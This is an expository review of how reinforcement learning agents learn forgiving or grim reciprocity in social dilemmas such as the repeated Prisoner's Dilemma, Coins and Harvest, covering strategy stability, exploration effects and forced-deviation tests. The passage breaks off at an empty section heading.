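# Forgiving and grim reciprocity in reinforcement learning agents playing social dilemmas

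## The games, the strategies and how to test for forgiveness

Reciprocity is cooperation that depends on how others behave. A reciprocating player helps a partner who helps and stops helping one who does not. Biologists and economists have long studied it through a two-player game, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Computer scientists now also study it in reinforcement learning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error. These agents play the same game or gather coins or apples in small simulated worlds.

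Forgiving and grim reciprocators can behave identically until a player defects. Forgiving agents then punish for a while and return to cooperating, whereas grim agents defect for the rest of the game, a strategy also called grim trigger. Learning agents often defect by accident because they have to try actions out to learn, so whether their cooperation lasts depends a good deal on which kind of reciprocity they acquire.

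### The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

In each round two players choose, at the same moment, whether to cooperate or defect. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, give the game these payoffs, with the row player's points first:

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
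| **Player defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns one point more than cooperating, whatever the co-player does: 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Yet two defectors get 1 point each, while two cooperators get 3 each. Game theorists label the four payoffs T (the temptation to defect, here 4), R (the reward for mutual cooperation, 3), P (the punishment for mutual defection, 1) and S (the sucker's payoff, 0). Leibo and colleagues call a game a social dilemma when R exceeds both P and S, when 2R exceeds T + S, and when players have a reason to defect, either greed (T > R) or fear (P > S). The Prisoner's Dilemma has both. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) explains that the condition on 2R means steady cooperation must earn more than alternating between cooperation and defection, a pattern that one famous strategy falls into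 after a mistake.

Much of the mathematics uses a special case, the donation game. A cooperator loses c and the co-player gains a larger benefit b, while defecting changes neither player's payoff. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) gives the payoffs as R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0. With b = 3 and c = 1, these are 2, −1, 3 and 0, and adding one point to each gives the table above. The ratio c/b, which compares the cooperator's loss with the co-player's gain, appears in nearly every result about this game.

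A selfish player should defect in a single round. But when the game is repeated, each player can respond to the other's last move, so defecting now may reduce later payoffs by more than it gains.

### Learning by reinforcement

A reinforcement learning agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each available action, given what the agent observes. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard formulation, in which the agent maximises the reward now, plus γ times the reward one step later, plus γ² times the next, and so on, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away still counts for 37% of its value, but at γ = 0.9 it counts for practically nothing. Since a defector gains at once and suffers any punishment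 later, a low discount factor can make punishment useless. Agents also need to explore. The exploration rate is how often an agent acts at random instead of taking the action it currently rates best, and in the experiments of Leibo and colleagues it fell from 1 to 0.1 during training. In self-play an agent trains against copies of itself or against others learning in the same way, so the behaviour it is adapting to keeps changing as it adapts.

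One learning rule recurs often enough to need its formula. In Q-learning the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted reward that follows from taking action a in situation s. After each step, with reward r and new situation s′, it updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here α is the learning rate, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new situation. In a repeated game, the situation can be just the two moves of the previous round, and the whole policy then fits in a short table. For larger worlds, researchers replace the table with a neural network.

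### Coins, Cleanup and Harvest

*Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) uses Coins, a two-player game on a five-by-five grid. Each player has a colour, and coins of both colours appear from time to time. Picking up any coin earns 1 point, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. The pair scores most when each player takes only its own colour, but each can gain points by taking the other's coins too. When both players take every coin they can, about half the coins they collect are the other player's colour. Each of those lowers the pair's total by 1 point and each of the rest raises it by 1, so the gains and losses roughly cancel. In the paper's tests, two such players averaged 2 points each per game, while two players who had learned to keep to their own colours averaged 68.

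Cleanup and Harvest take more players, and each player sees only part of the map. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, ran both with groups of five. In Cleanup, agents earn 1 point for each apple they eat from a field, and apples appear more slowly as waste fills a separate body of water. The game starts with the waste just past the level at which nothing grows, so somebody has to leave the field and clean before anyone can eat. Cleaning earns no points, so an agent does best by staying among the apples while others clean, but if every agent does this, they all get zero.

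In Harvest, agents face the opposite problem of having to hold back. An apple again earns 1 point, and apples grow back faster where other apples remain nearby. In Hughes and colleagues' version, an empty spot has a 5% chance per step of growing an apple when three or more apples are within two squares, a 0.5% chance when only one is, and no chance when none are. A patch that agents strip bare stays bare until the game resets after 1,000 steps. Each agent gains by picking fast, but if all of them do, the apples run out.

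Both games can include a sanction, an action that takes reward or time from another agent. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) introduced the original Harvest game and gave agents a time-out beam, which removes any agent it hits from the game for 25 steps. Neither agent gains or loses points directly, but the target misses its chance to eat and the shooter spends a little time aiming. Hughes and colleagues replaced it with a fining beam, which takes 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the target, the value of fifty apples. A hit from either beam may not be a punishment, since an agent may remove a rival simply to get at the apples. Experimenters therefore have to establish whom agents hit, and when, before they can call the behavior reciprocity.

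No single action in these games always counts as cooperation. Taking an apple in Harvest is harmless in a dense patch but ruinous in a sparse one. In Cleanup, an agent walking away from the water may be shirking, or may have just finished a long stint of cleaning. Leibo and colleagues therefore treat cooperativeness as a property of whole policies rather than single actions, and call games of this kind sequential social dilemmas. To show that a game qualifies, they train cooperative and uncooperative policies, play them against each other, and check whether the average scores satisfy the inequalities for T, R, P and S. In an apple-gathering game, they classified policies by how often the agent fired its beam, with one threshold for "cooperative" and another for "defecting", and left policies in between unclassified. For groups, Hughes and colleagues imposed the behavior by barring some Harvest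 agents from picking in sparse areas and removing some Cleanup agents' ability to clean. They then compared what cooperators and defectors earned at each level of cooperation.

This makes reciprocating harder than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The agent has to judge from a stream of movements whether a co-player is defecting. It also needs some memory, because the grid shows where the coins are but not who took the last one. Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that agents who see only the current screen cannot sustain cooperation in Coins, since they cannot make their actions depend on earlier behavior.

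### Five strategies with one round of memory

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, one can write a strategy down in full. A memory-one strategy depends only on what both players did in the previous round. That round has four possible outcomes, so four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome, describe the strategy completely. In the table, the first letter is the player's own last move and the second is the co-player's.

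| Strategy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | q | 1 | q |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All of these strategies except always defect cooperate in the first round. Tit-for-tat then copies the co-player's last move. Generous tit-for-tat does the same, but cooperates after a defection with a fixed probability q. Both ignore the player's own last move, which makes them *reactive* strategies that two numbers can describe. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, call these numbers reciprocity (p, the chance of cooperating after the co-player cooperated) and forgiveness (q, the chance of cooperating after it defected). Written as (p, q), always defect is (0, 0), tit-for-tat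 is (1, 0) and unconditional cooperation is (1, 1).

Generosity encourages cooperation only up to a limit. In the donation game, an extra act of cooperation lowers a player's payoff by c and raises the chance that a reactive co-player cooperates next from q to p, which is worth b(p − q). Against a generous co-player with p = 1, cooperating is therefore worthwhile only if q is below 1 − c/b, which is 2/3 when b = 3 and c = 1. If q is higher, the player does better by defecting and relying on the co-player's forgiveness.

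Win-stay, lose-shift, also known as Pavlov, repeats the last move after a good payoff (3 or 4) and changes it after a bad one (0 or 1). Grim trigger cooperates until the first deviation and then always defects. The general form requires unlimited memory, but the one-round version needs only the previous round, because the player's own defection in that round shows that a deviation has already occurred. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) has the grim player react only to the co-player's defections, whereas in the table the player's own slip also triggers defection. Reacting only to the co-player delays the collapse of cooperation by one round.

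In an agent that learns its policy as a table, grim trigger and the more forgiving win-stay, lose-shift can differ in a single entry, the move after both players have defected. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* that both strategies retaliate against a lone defector, but only win-stay, lose-shift then restores cooperation.

### Leniency, severity and forgiveness

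In everyday use, "forgiving" can refer to how much it takes to provoke a player into punishing, how severe the punishment is, or how long it lasts. These can vary independently. A player who lets a first defection pass is lenient, whereas forgiveness in the strict sense means returning to cooperation after retaliating. A player who overlooks one defection but defects forever after the second is lenient but grim. Tit-for-tat is forgiving but not lenient, since it punishes the first defection and stops once the co-player has cooperated.

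The agent that Lerer and Peysakhovich built for Coins keeps a running total of what its co-player has gained by departing from the cooperative policy. It cooperates while the total is below a threshold. Above the threshold, it plays a defecting policy for k steps, just long enough for the co-player to lose more than a chosen multiple of what it gained, and then goes back to cooperating. The threshold sets the agent's leniency separately from the length of its punishment, k. Unlike tit-for-tat, which waits for a cooperative move before it forgives, this agent resumes cooperating after k steps whatever the co-player did in the meantime.

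In other designs, how easily an agent is provoked and how quickly it forgives cannot be adjusted separately. Robert Axelrod, the political scientist who ran the best-known tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, attributed tit-for-tat's success to its being nice (it starts by cooperating), clear, provocable and forgiving. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) used these four properties as a specification for learning agents that match a co-player's recent good or bad conduct. A single parameter controls how quickly the influence of past conduct fades. Slower fading makes an agent both easier to provoke and slower to forgive.

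The q of a reactive strategy also combines leniency and forgiveness. Cooperating right after a first defection is leniency, while cooperating after a defection during an ongoing exchange of defections is closer to forgiveness. A study that reports only a high q has measured readiness to cooperate after defection without separating the two.

The severity of punishment is barely an issue in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player can only defect or not, but it matters a great deal in other games. A seller can answer a rival's price cut with a small cut or a ruinous one, and when apples are scarce, losing 50 points is a much heavier penalty than sitting out for 25 steps.

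### One mistake, four outcomes

Suppose two players with the same strategy have been cooperating and one of them defects once by accident. The table shows their moves in each round, with the accidental defector's move written first. For the generous pair, q is 1/3, and the row shows one typical run.

| Pair | The slip | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | DC | DD | DD | DD | DD |
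| Tit-for-tat | DC | CD | DC | CD | DC |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | DC | DD | CC | CC | CC |
| Generous tit-for-tat | DC | CD | DC | CC | CC |

After a single defection, two grim players never cooperate again, and their income drops from 3 points a round to 1. Two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting, each punishing the other's last defection, and average 2 points a round for as long as this lasts. So tit-for-tat forgives a co-player who returns to cooperation unprompted, but it cannot end a cycle of retaliation with another tit-for-tat player.

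Two players using win-stay, lose-shift recover from a slip after one round of mutual defection. The player who slipped earned 4 points and so defects again, while the other earned 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn only 1 point and switch, so they are cooperating again by the second round after the slip.

Generous players escape the echo by chance. In each round after the slip, until cooperation returns, exactly one player is responding to a defection and cooperates anyway with probability 1/3, so cooperation returns after three rounds on average. Under the payoffs above, the generous pair loses six points in expectation. The win-stay, lose-shift pair also loses six, because its one round of mutual defection loses twice as many points as a round in which only one player defects.

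With repeated errors the gap widens. If each player makes the wrong move 1% of the time, a cooperating pair completes a round without error with probability 0.99², or about 98%, so the first defection comes after about 50 rounds on average. Two grim players then never, or almost never, cooperate again. Under the one-round version of the rule, they restart only if both err in the same round of mutual defection, which happens about once in 10,000 rounds. In the long run, both cooperate in 0.5% of rounds. Exploration has the same effect as error. With two actions, an exploration rate of 0.1 produces the wrong move 5% of the time, and a grim pair then cooperates for about ten rounds before the first defection.

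### What average scores leave out

Reward is a poor measure of whether a trained agent is forgiving. If nobody defects by mistake, two grim players earn the same 3 points a round as two forgiving ones. If somebody does, the grim pair's score falls to what two unconditional defectors earn, so the score doesn't distinguish grim players from unconditional defectors.

Something close to this happened in Coins. Lerer and Peysakhovich scored agents on how much they earn against a copy of themselves, how well they hold up against a defector, and how much more a co-player gains by cooperating with them than by defecting. Their grim agent scored 2, 0 and −59, and an agent trained to be selfish scored 2, 0 and −58. The grim agent treated any action that differed from its cooperative policy's choice as a defection, so it soon began defecting permanently. Nobody could tell from these scores that it had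 ever been willing to cooperate.

Larger groups are also hard to score. Perolat and colleagues argue that no single number can track a group with mixed motives, and they report four measures: total reward, equality, how late in the game agents are still collecting, and how little time they spend in time-out. All four average over a whole game, so they do not show what followed a particular defection.

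A more targeted test is to pair an agent with a constant cooperator and then with a constant defector, and see whether it defects more against the defector. This detects reciprocity but not forgiveness, because neither co-player ever changes its behavior. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger give identical results, since both never defect against the cooperator and defect against the defector in every round after the first. Against a constant defector, win-stay, lose-shift defects only every other round, and generous tit-for-tat with q = 1/3 defects in about two rounds out of three, so the strategies that recover best from mistakes look like weaker reciprocators. To observe forgiveness, an experimenter needs a co-player that defects and then stops.

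### The forced-deviation test

The method for testing forgiveness comes from a pricing game in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano and colleagues, 2020). Two Q-learning sellers repeatedly set prices, each choosing from 15 options. Cooperation means that both keep prices high, at the customers' expense, and defection means undercutting the other seller. Once the sellers' behaviour had settled, the experimenters forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. They then let both follow the strategies they had learned and recorded every price. The other seller cut its own price in response, but in most cases both were back at the old level after five to seven periods, and grim trigger never appeared.

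Such a test also measures the punishment's severity, by the depth of the first response, and its length, by the time until both agents return to their earlier behaviour. Repeating the test with smaller deviations shows how large a deviation the agents tolerate. Calvano and colleagues tried every possible size of price cut, and also a deviation lasting five periods. In Coins or Harvest, the experimenter has to force a series of moves rather than one, for example by making an agent collect coins of the other agent's colour for twenty steps.

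A price drop followed by a return is not enough to show punishment and forgiveness. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) rebuilt the pricing game, trained 1,024 pairs and reproduced this pattern in nearly all of them. Then they forced a seller to *raise* its price, which gave the rival no reason to punish it. In 960 pairs the rival still cut its price, just as it had after being undercut, and the same return followed. The return happens because, with learning switched off, each of the 225 combinations of last period's prices leads to exactly one next combination, and in 914 pairs all 225 eventually led to the same resting point or cycle. Those pairs would have returned after any disturbance. Even pairs of randomly filled tables came back to where they had been in 70% of trials, compared with 99% for trained pairs.

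Calvano and colleagues argued against a purely mechanical reading. After a small forced price cut, both sellers lowered their prices further before recovering, which looks like a price war rather than a simple return to the earlier price. This doesn't settle the matter, because a fixed table can produce low prices on the way back to the earlier price even if none of its entries were learned as a deterrent.

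Agents that return to cooperation from every starting point can still be using reciprocal strategies. Two memory-one players have only four possible combinations of moves, so every case can be checked by hand. Two win-stay, lose-shift players reach mutual cooperation from all four, whereas two grim players cooperate only if they start in mutual cooperation and otherwise end in permanent defection. The forced-deviation test therefore distinguishes a forgiving pair from a grim pair, but it doesn't show whether either agent on its own has a rule for responding to defection.

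To test for forgiveness, the experimenter has to change the partner. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched sellers from separate training runs, with learning off. An index of coordination, which runs from 0 at competitive prices to 1 at monopoly prices, fell from 0.67 to 0.13, so whatever had held prices up was specific to sellers that had trained together. They also wrote one forgiving and one grim strategy by hand, using tables the same size as the learned strategies' tables. They set each against a scripted rival that cooperated, undercut for five periods and then cooperated again. The forgiving strategy punished the rival for exactly those five periods and then cooperated again, while the grim one never returned to cooperation.

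## Which reciprocal strategies are stable for learning agents

A forced-deviation test examines agents after training, but we can use theory beforehand to work out which strategies learning can sustain. A learning agent changes its behaviour whenever another action looks better, so a strategy lasts only if an agent playing against it has no reason to do anything else. Geng and colleagues find that, among strategies with one round of memory, only two reciprocal ones can meet this standard, grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift. Grim trigger meets it in more games, but patient agents that explore have a reason to abandon it.

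### The stability test

Start with a strategy that both agents use. For each situation and each action, calculate the discounted reward an agent gets by taking that action once and following the strategy afterwards. The strategy passes if the action it prescribes is strictly the best one in every situation, including those the pair rarely reaches. The calculation uses a Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Q(s′, g(s′))

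Here g(s′) is the action the strategy prescribes in the next situation s′. The immediate reward r and the probabilities P are averages over the co-player's moves, including exploratory ones. With four situations and two actions, the equations have eight unknowns and can be solved by hand.

A strategy is stable if the action it prescribes is strictly better than the alternatives in every state. Suppose the prescribed action is always better by at least 0.4 points. As long as every estimate is within 0.2 of its correct value, neither agent changes its preferred action. Each agent is therefore learning about a co-player whose behaviour stays fixed, so its estimates drift back to the correct values. Geng and colleagues prove this for Q-learners with small learning rates. They also prove that learning cannot settle on a strategy if its prescribed action is strictly worse in any state. Prescribing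 strictly better actions also guarantees stability for actor–critic learners, which store their policy separately from their value estimates.

Always defect is stable at every discount factor, because cooperating with a co-player who will defect regardless only lowers an agent's payoff by c. Unconditional cooperation is unstable because the co-player will cooperate regardless, so the agent gets a higher payoff by defecting.

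### How long a punishment has to last

Without exploration, the conditions for the two reciprocal strategies follow from what a single defection gains and loses. In the donation game a defector saves c at once. Against grim it then loses b − c, the value of mutual cooperation, in every later round, so grim deters defection if

c < (b − c)(γ + γ² + γ³ + …), which simplifies to γ > c/b.

An agent that defects once against win-stay, lose-shift gains c immediately and loses b − c in the next round only, when both agents defect. The stability condition is therefore c < γ(b − c), or γ > c/(b − c). When b/c = 2, the loss equals the gain before discounting, so no discount factor below 1 is high enough. Of the two strategies, only grim can be stable at this ratio.

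Both thresholds were already known in a more general form. Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, had two agents take turns learning the best reply to each other's current strategy. They checked all 16 deterministic memory-one strategies and found three that are best replies to themselves over a range of discount factors γ. Always defect qualifies at any γ, grim when γ > (T − R)/(T − P), and win-stay, lose-shift when γ > (T − R)/(R − P). *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) gives the same list for self-play. Geng and colleagues add a proof that learning returns to these strategies after a small disturbance, and they analyze the effect of exploration.

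Punishment lasts either one round or forever partly because the agents' memory is short. *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (Ueda, 2021) studies agents that remember two rounds. One equilibrium is the All-or-None strategy, which cooperates only if the two players' moves matched in each of the last two rounds. After a deviation, a pair using it defects for two rounds and then cooperates again. In the donation game, Ueda's condition for this equilibrium reduces to c < (b − c)(γ + γ²), which is the earlier inequality with two terms. The table gives the lowest discount factor that sustains the equilibrium without exploration.

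| Strategy | Rounds of mutual defection | b/c = 3 | b/c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 0.50 | none |
| All-or-None | 2 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Grim trigger | unlimited | 0.33 | 0.50 |

When b/c = 2, only grim can be stable for agents that remember one round, but a forgiving strategy can be stable for any agents that remember two rounds and have a discount factor above 0.62.

Ueda's other two examples are delayed versions of grim and of win-stay, lose-shift, which respond only to the round before last. Odd and even rounds are then like two separate games with a discount factor of γ², so the thresholds for γ become the square roots of the originals. After one mistaken defection, a delayed-grim pair cooperates in every other round forever. Ueda also proves that memory-one equilibria remain equilibria when the learners have longer memories, because a player can best respond to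 a memory-one strategy by looking back only one round. Grim therefore remains an equilibrium even when longer memory adds forgiving options.

### Why tit-for-tat fails

Tit-for-tat, the best-known reciprocal strategy, never passes the test. Take b = 3 and c = 1, and suppose an agent has just cooperated while its tit-for-tat co-player defected. The co-player will cooperate next. If the agent also follows tit-for-tat, the two alternate defections and the agent's payoffs are 3, −1, 3, −1, ..., with a discounted total of (3 − γ)/(1 − γ²). If the agent keeps cooperating instead, it gets 2 in every round, for a total of 2/(1 − γ). Cooperating is therefore better whenever γ exceeds 1/3.

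An agent with a discount factor below 1/3 has no reason to cooperate with tit-for-tat. Any agent patient enough to cooperate is also patient enough to forgive a defection, so it never gains by retaliating as tit-for-tat prescribes.

The general argument rests on how little a tit-for-tat player looks at. It reacts only to the agent's last move, so cooperating has the same value whatever happened before. Geng and colleagues calculate the advantage of cooperating over defecting, with exploration rate ε, as

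[γb(1 − ε) − c] / [1 − γ²(1 − ε)]

in all four situations. If this is positive the agent should always cooperate, and if it is negative the agent should always defect. Tit-for-tat would need it to be positive in two situations and negative in the other two. Usui and Ueda note one exception, which in the donation game without exploration is a discount factor of exactly c/b. There every choice ties, and any small error in the estimates is enough to change the agent's behaviour. With other payoffs the best reply can be stranger. For R = 4, S = 0, T = 6, P = 1 and a discount factor between 0.2 and 0.5, it is to alternate between cooperating and defecting.

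A patient learner facing tit-for-tat thus learns to cooperate unconditionally, and its co-player can then profit by defecting. In *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Kim, Choi and Baek (2021) trace the same path from tit-for-tat to unconditional cooperation to always defect, and show that the argument covers every reactive strategy. Without discounting, the best reply to a reactive strategy is unconditional cooperation if p − q is above c/b, the limit on generosity derived earlier, and always defect if it is below.

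Generous tit-for-tat fails for this reason too. All replies tie when q is exactly at the limit, 1 − c/b, so a Q-learner that plays its best-rated action has no strict reason to cooperate after a defection exactly a third of the time. However, generous tit-for-tat does appear when Geng and colleagues' learners choose among whole strategies instead of single moves.

### How exploration undermines grim

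When agents explore at rate ε, Geng and colleagues find that grim is stable if

2c / [b(1 − ε)(2 − ε)] < γ < 2c / [(1 − ε)(bε + 2c)],

while win-stay, lose-shift needs ε below 1 − c/b and

γ > c / [(1 − ε)(b(1 − ε) − c)].

For b = 3 and c = 1 these give the following ranges.

| Strategy | No exploration | Exploration rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | any γ | any γ |
| Grim trigger | γ above 0.333 | γ between 0.390 and 0.966 |
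| Win-stay, lose-shift | γ above 0.500 | γ above 0.654 |

When both agents explore, grim is stable at a discount factor of γ = 0.5, but win-stay, lose-shift is not. Both are stable at γ = 0.9, and only win-stay, lose-shift is stable at γ = 0.99. Exploration raises the minimum γ at which each strategy is stable because accidental defections make a cooperative relationship less valuable and deterrence less reliable.

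Grim also becomes unstable when the discount factor γ is too high. Suppose two grim agents with γ = 0.99 and an exploration rate of 0.1 are stuck in mutual defection. If one of them cooperates, it loses 1 point, but there is a 5% chance that the co-player explores and cooperates in the same round, which restarts cooperation between memory-one grim players. The agent then expects 1.85 points a round instead of 0.15 until the co-player next explores and defects, after 20 rounds on average. With discounting, this adds about 28.6 points. The expected gain is 0.05 × 0.99 × 28.6, or 1.41 points, which exceeds the 1 point lost, so the agent learns to cooperate where grim prescribes defection. At γ = 0.9, restored cooperation adds only 11.7 points, the expected gain drops to 0.53, and grim remains stable.

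Exploring less does not make grim stable for very patient agents. Accidents that could restart cooperation become rarer, but cooperation also lasts longer once restarted, and the two effects cancel for an agent that barely discounts. In that limit, grim is unstable whenever b(1 − ε) exceeds 2c. Cutting the exploration rate to 0.01 in the example only moves the upper limit to 0.995. When b/c is 2 or less, restarting cooperation is never worthwhile, so there is no upper limit.

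All this applies to the version of grim that remembers only one round. A grim player with unlimited memory would keep defecting even after a chance round of mutual cooperation, so nobody would gain by trying to restart cooperation. But a learner that sees only the previous round cannot learn that strategy.

With no discounting and very rare errors, Kim and colleagues find that grim is a best reply to itself only if c exceeds b/3, whereas Geng and colleagues' formulas put the corresponding limit at b/2. The limits differ because Geng and colleagues use Q-learning, which values the next situation by its best available action. This amounts to assuming that the agent itself will make no more mistakes. Kim and colleagues count both players' mistakes, so restored cooperation breaks down twice as fast, restarting it is worth less, and grim is a best reply to itself in more games. In both models,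 win-stay, lose-shift is a best reply to itself only if c is below b/2.

Geng and colleagues also ran simulations with b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.999. Their Q-learners began by preferring defection in every situation, and the exploration rate fell from 1 to 0.01. Across 100 runs, the agents typically moved from always defect to win-stay, lose-shift. This confirms that learners can reach the forgiving strategy, but it is little evidence that they prefer it to grim, because at the final exploration rate grim is stable only up to γ = 0.985. A run at γ = 0.9, where both strategies are stable, would be a fairer comparison.

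### Punishments that agents rarely see

The stability test assumes that agents keep visiting every situation and so learn what each action is worth there, which grim makes difficult. Usui and Ueda trained a Q-learner against a fixed grim opponent, with the payoffs 4, 0, 6 and 1 given above and a discount factor of 0.2. At that discount factor, the threat of permanent defection is too weak to deter defection, so the learner should always defect, but it learned grim.

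The cause was a lack of data. The learner's first defection ended mutual cooperation for good, so it updated its estimate of that move's value only once. With a learning rate of 0.2, one update moves the estimate only a fifth of the way to the new value. When Usui and Ueda made the opponent err 1% of the time, mutual cooperation occasionally came back, and the learner correctly learned to always defect. At γ = 0.9 it learned grim with or without the errors. A learner that cooperates with a grim partner may therefore have learned accurately how defection is punished, or may have had too little experience of defecting.

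Kim and colleagues study a related problem in which players choose a strategy after watching others play. These observers see moves but not strategies, and too few rounds to learn how others respond to rare mistakes. A population that almost always cooperates could be using win-stay, lose-shift, unconditional cooperation, or a strategy that defects only after mutual defection. An observer who considers these equally likely does best by choosing win-stay, lose-shift, provided c is below 2b/9. A population using win-stay, lose-shift therefore passes it on to observers who have never seen how it responds to a mistake. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium, in which the players' choices are best given their beliefs and nothing they observe contradicts those beliefs.

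Always defect lacks this property. An observer who sees near-universal defection cannot tell whether the players always defect, play grim, or cooperate only after exactly one of the two defected. If the observer gives all three equal weight, it should try win-stay, lose-shift when the cost of cooperation, c, is below 16b/33. At a higher cost it should choose grim, and defection continues. These players calculate best replies instead of learning by trial and error, and the exact thresholds depend on the equal weights. Still, they show a way for a forgiving strategy to enter a defecting population that the stability test does not consider.

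### When the environment does the punishing

Agents in Harvest can respond to the state of the apples as well as to each other. Geng and colleagues model this with a game that has two states, healthy and degraded. Each round is a donation game with cost c and a benefit of b_A in the healthy state or a smaller b_B in the degraded state. The next round is healthy if both agents cooperate and degraded if either defects. The agents see only the current state.

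Two cooperative strategies can be stable. One cooperates only while the environment is healthy and, when agents don't explore, is stable only if γ > c/b_A. The other cooperates whether or not the environment is healthy and is stable only if γ > c/(b_A − b_B).

The first is grim in another form. Geng and colleagues say that the two games formally correspond, and their formulas confirm this. When b_A = b_B = b, the states differ only in name, and "healthy" just means that both agents cooperated in the previous round. Cooperating only when healthy is then exactly memory-one grim, and the stability conditions, including the upper limit on γ, become grim's. The strategy that cooperates in both states becomes unconditional cooperation, which is never stable, and its threshold accordingly goes to infinity.

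When b_A is clearly larger than b_B, cooperating in both states becomes stable because a defector spends the next round in the degraded state and loses b_A − b_B, even if its co-player never retaliates. With benefits of 5 and 2, a cost of 1 and γ = 0.999, simulated agents that started out defecting learned to cooperate in both states. An observer who saw cooperation return after a deviation might call the agents forgiving, although neither was reacting to the other. Similarly, an agent that picks carefully while apples are plentiful and strips the patch once they are scarce may seem to follow a grim strategy without punishing anyone.

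Without exploration, grim reciprocity can be stable in larger groups than forgiving reciprocity. In a second model, k agents contribute to a common pot, and each contribution grows by a factor of 2.8 in the healthy state and 1.2 in the degraded one. The chance of degradation equals the fraction of agents who defect, and the environment recovers only if everyone cooperates in the same round. A lone defector in a large group is unlikely to degrade the environment, so only a severe penalty deters it. With γ = 0.9, Geng and colleagues' conditions allow cooperation in both states (the forgiving version) for groups of up to four, and cooperation only in the healthy state (the grim version) for groups of up to 18. At γ = 0.99 the limits are four and 180. With exploration, accidental defections would soon degrade the environment in a large group playing the grim version, and recovery would require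 every agent to cooperate by accident in the same round.

### What stability leaves open

Several strategies can be stable at once, and the test does not predict which one learners will reach. Always defect is stable throughout the repeated donation game, so agents that reach it under the averaged learning equations stay there. Geng and colleagues' simulated agents did leave it, because each update used a sample of only 64 interactions and the resulting noise occasionally shifted their estimates enough to change their strategy.

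Komatsu (2026), in *Symmetric solution of the Bellman optimality equation for repeated harmony game*, shows that what agents learn can depend on their initial exploration rate and estimates, even in a game where cooperating always earns more than defecting. Three strategies can satisfy the Bellman optimality equation when both agents use them: unconditional cooperation, win-stay lose-shift, and a strategy that cooperates only after mutual defection. Two agents using the third strategy alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and earn half of what they could. When the exploration rate started at 1, both agents learned unconditional cooperation in all 1,000 runs. When it started at 0.02, the result depended on their initial estimates. Pairs that started out favouring win-stay lose-shift kept it in 999 runs, and pairs that started with the third strategy kept it in 993.

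Cooperation can also persist when no cooperative strategy is stable. Geng and colleagues show that Q-learners without memory, which cannot reciprocate, can still cooperate most of the time in the one-round donation game. This happens if their initial value estimates are high enough and they explore little enough (a rate below 0.42 for b = 3 and c = 1). Whenever both agents switch to defecting, their estimate for defection drops quickly. They rarely try cooperation meanwhile, so their estimate for cooperation stays high and they switch back. Sustained cooperation between Q-learners is therefore not in itself evidence of reciprocity.

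The proofs also deal with very small settings. An agent that remembers one round faces four situations and has 16 deterministic strategies. With two rounds of memory, there are 16 situations and 65,536 strategies, too many for Ueda to check individually, so the three examples above may not be the only equilibria. Usui and Ueda left open whether two agents could settle on different strategies. The general theorem applies to any game with finitely many situations, but using it requires writing out a complete strategy and checking every situation, which is impractical for Coins or Harvest. Agents in those games also usually run on neural networks, where learning about one situation changes behaviour in others. The proof relies on a table whose entries change one at a time.

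## What pairs of Q-learners learn in repeated games

According to stability theory, a pair of Q-learners that remember one round could settle on only three strategies: always defect, grim trigger, and win-stay lose-shift. Usui and Ueda did not determine whether the two agents could settle on different strategies. Meylahn and Janssen (2021), in *Limiting dynamics for Q-learning with memory one in two-player, two-action games*, answered this by working out which strategies are best replies to each other. In every equilibrium they found for the Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents play the same strategy, which is one of these three.

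In an early experiment by Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites in 1996, Q-learners found the best reply to a fixed tit-for-tat player but had trouble cooperating with each other. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, suggest that these runs were too short, with too little exploration, for much cooperation to appear. Later simulations have produced cooperation in most runs, but only under some settings, and it was nearly always of the forgiving kind.

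### The settings that matter

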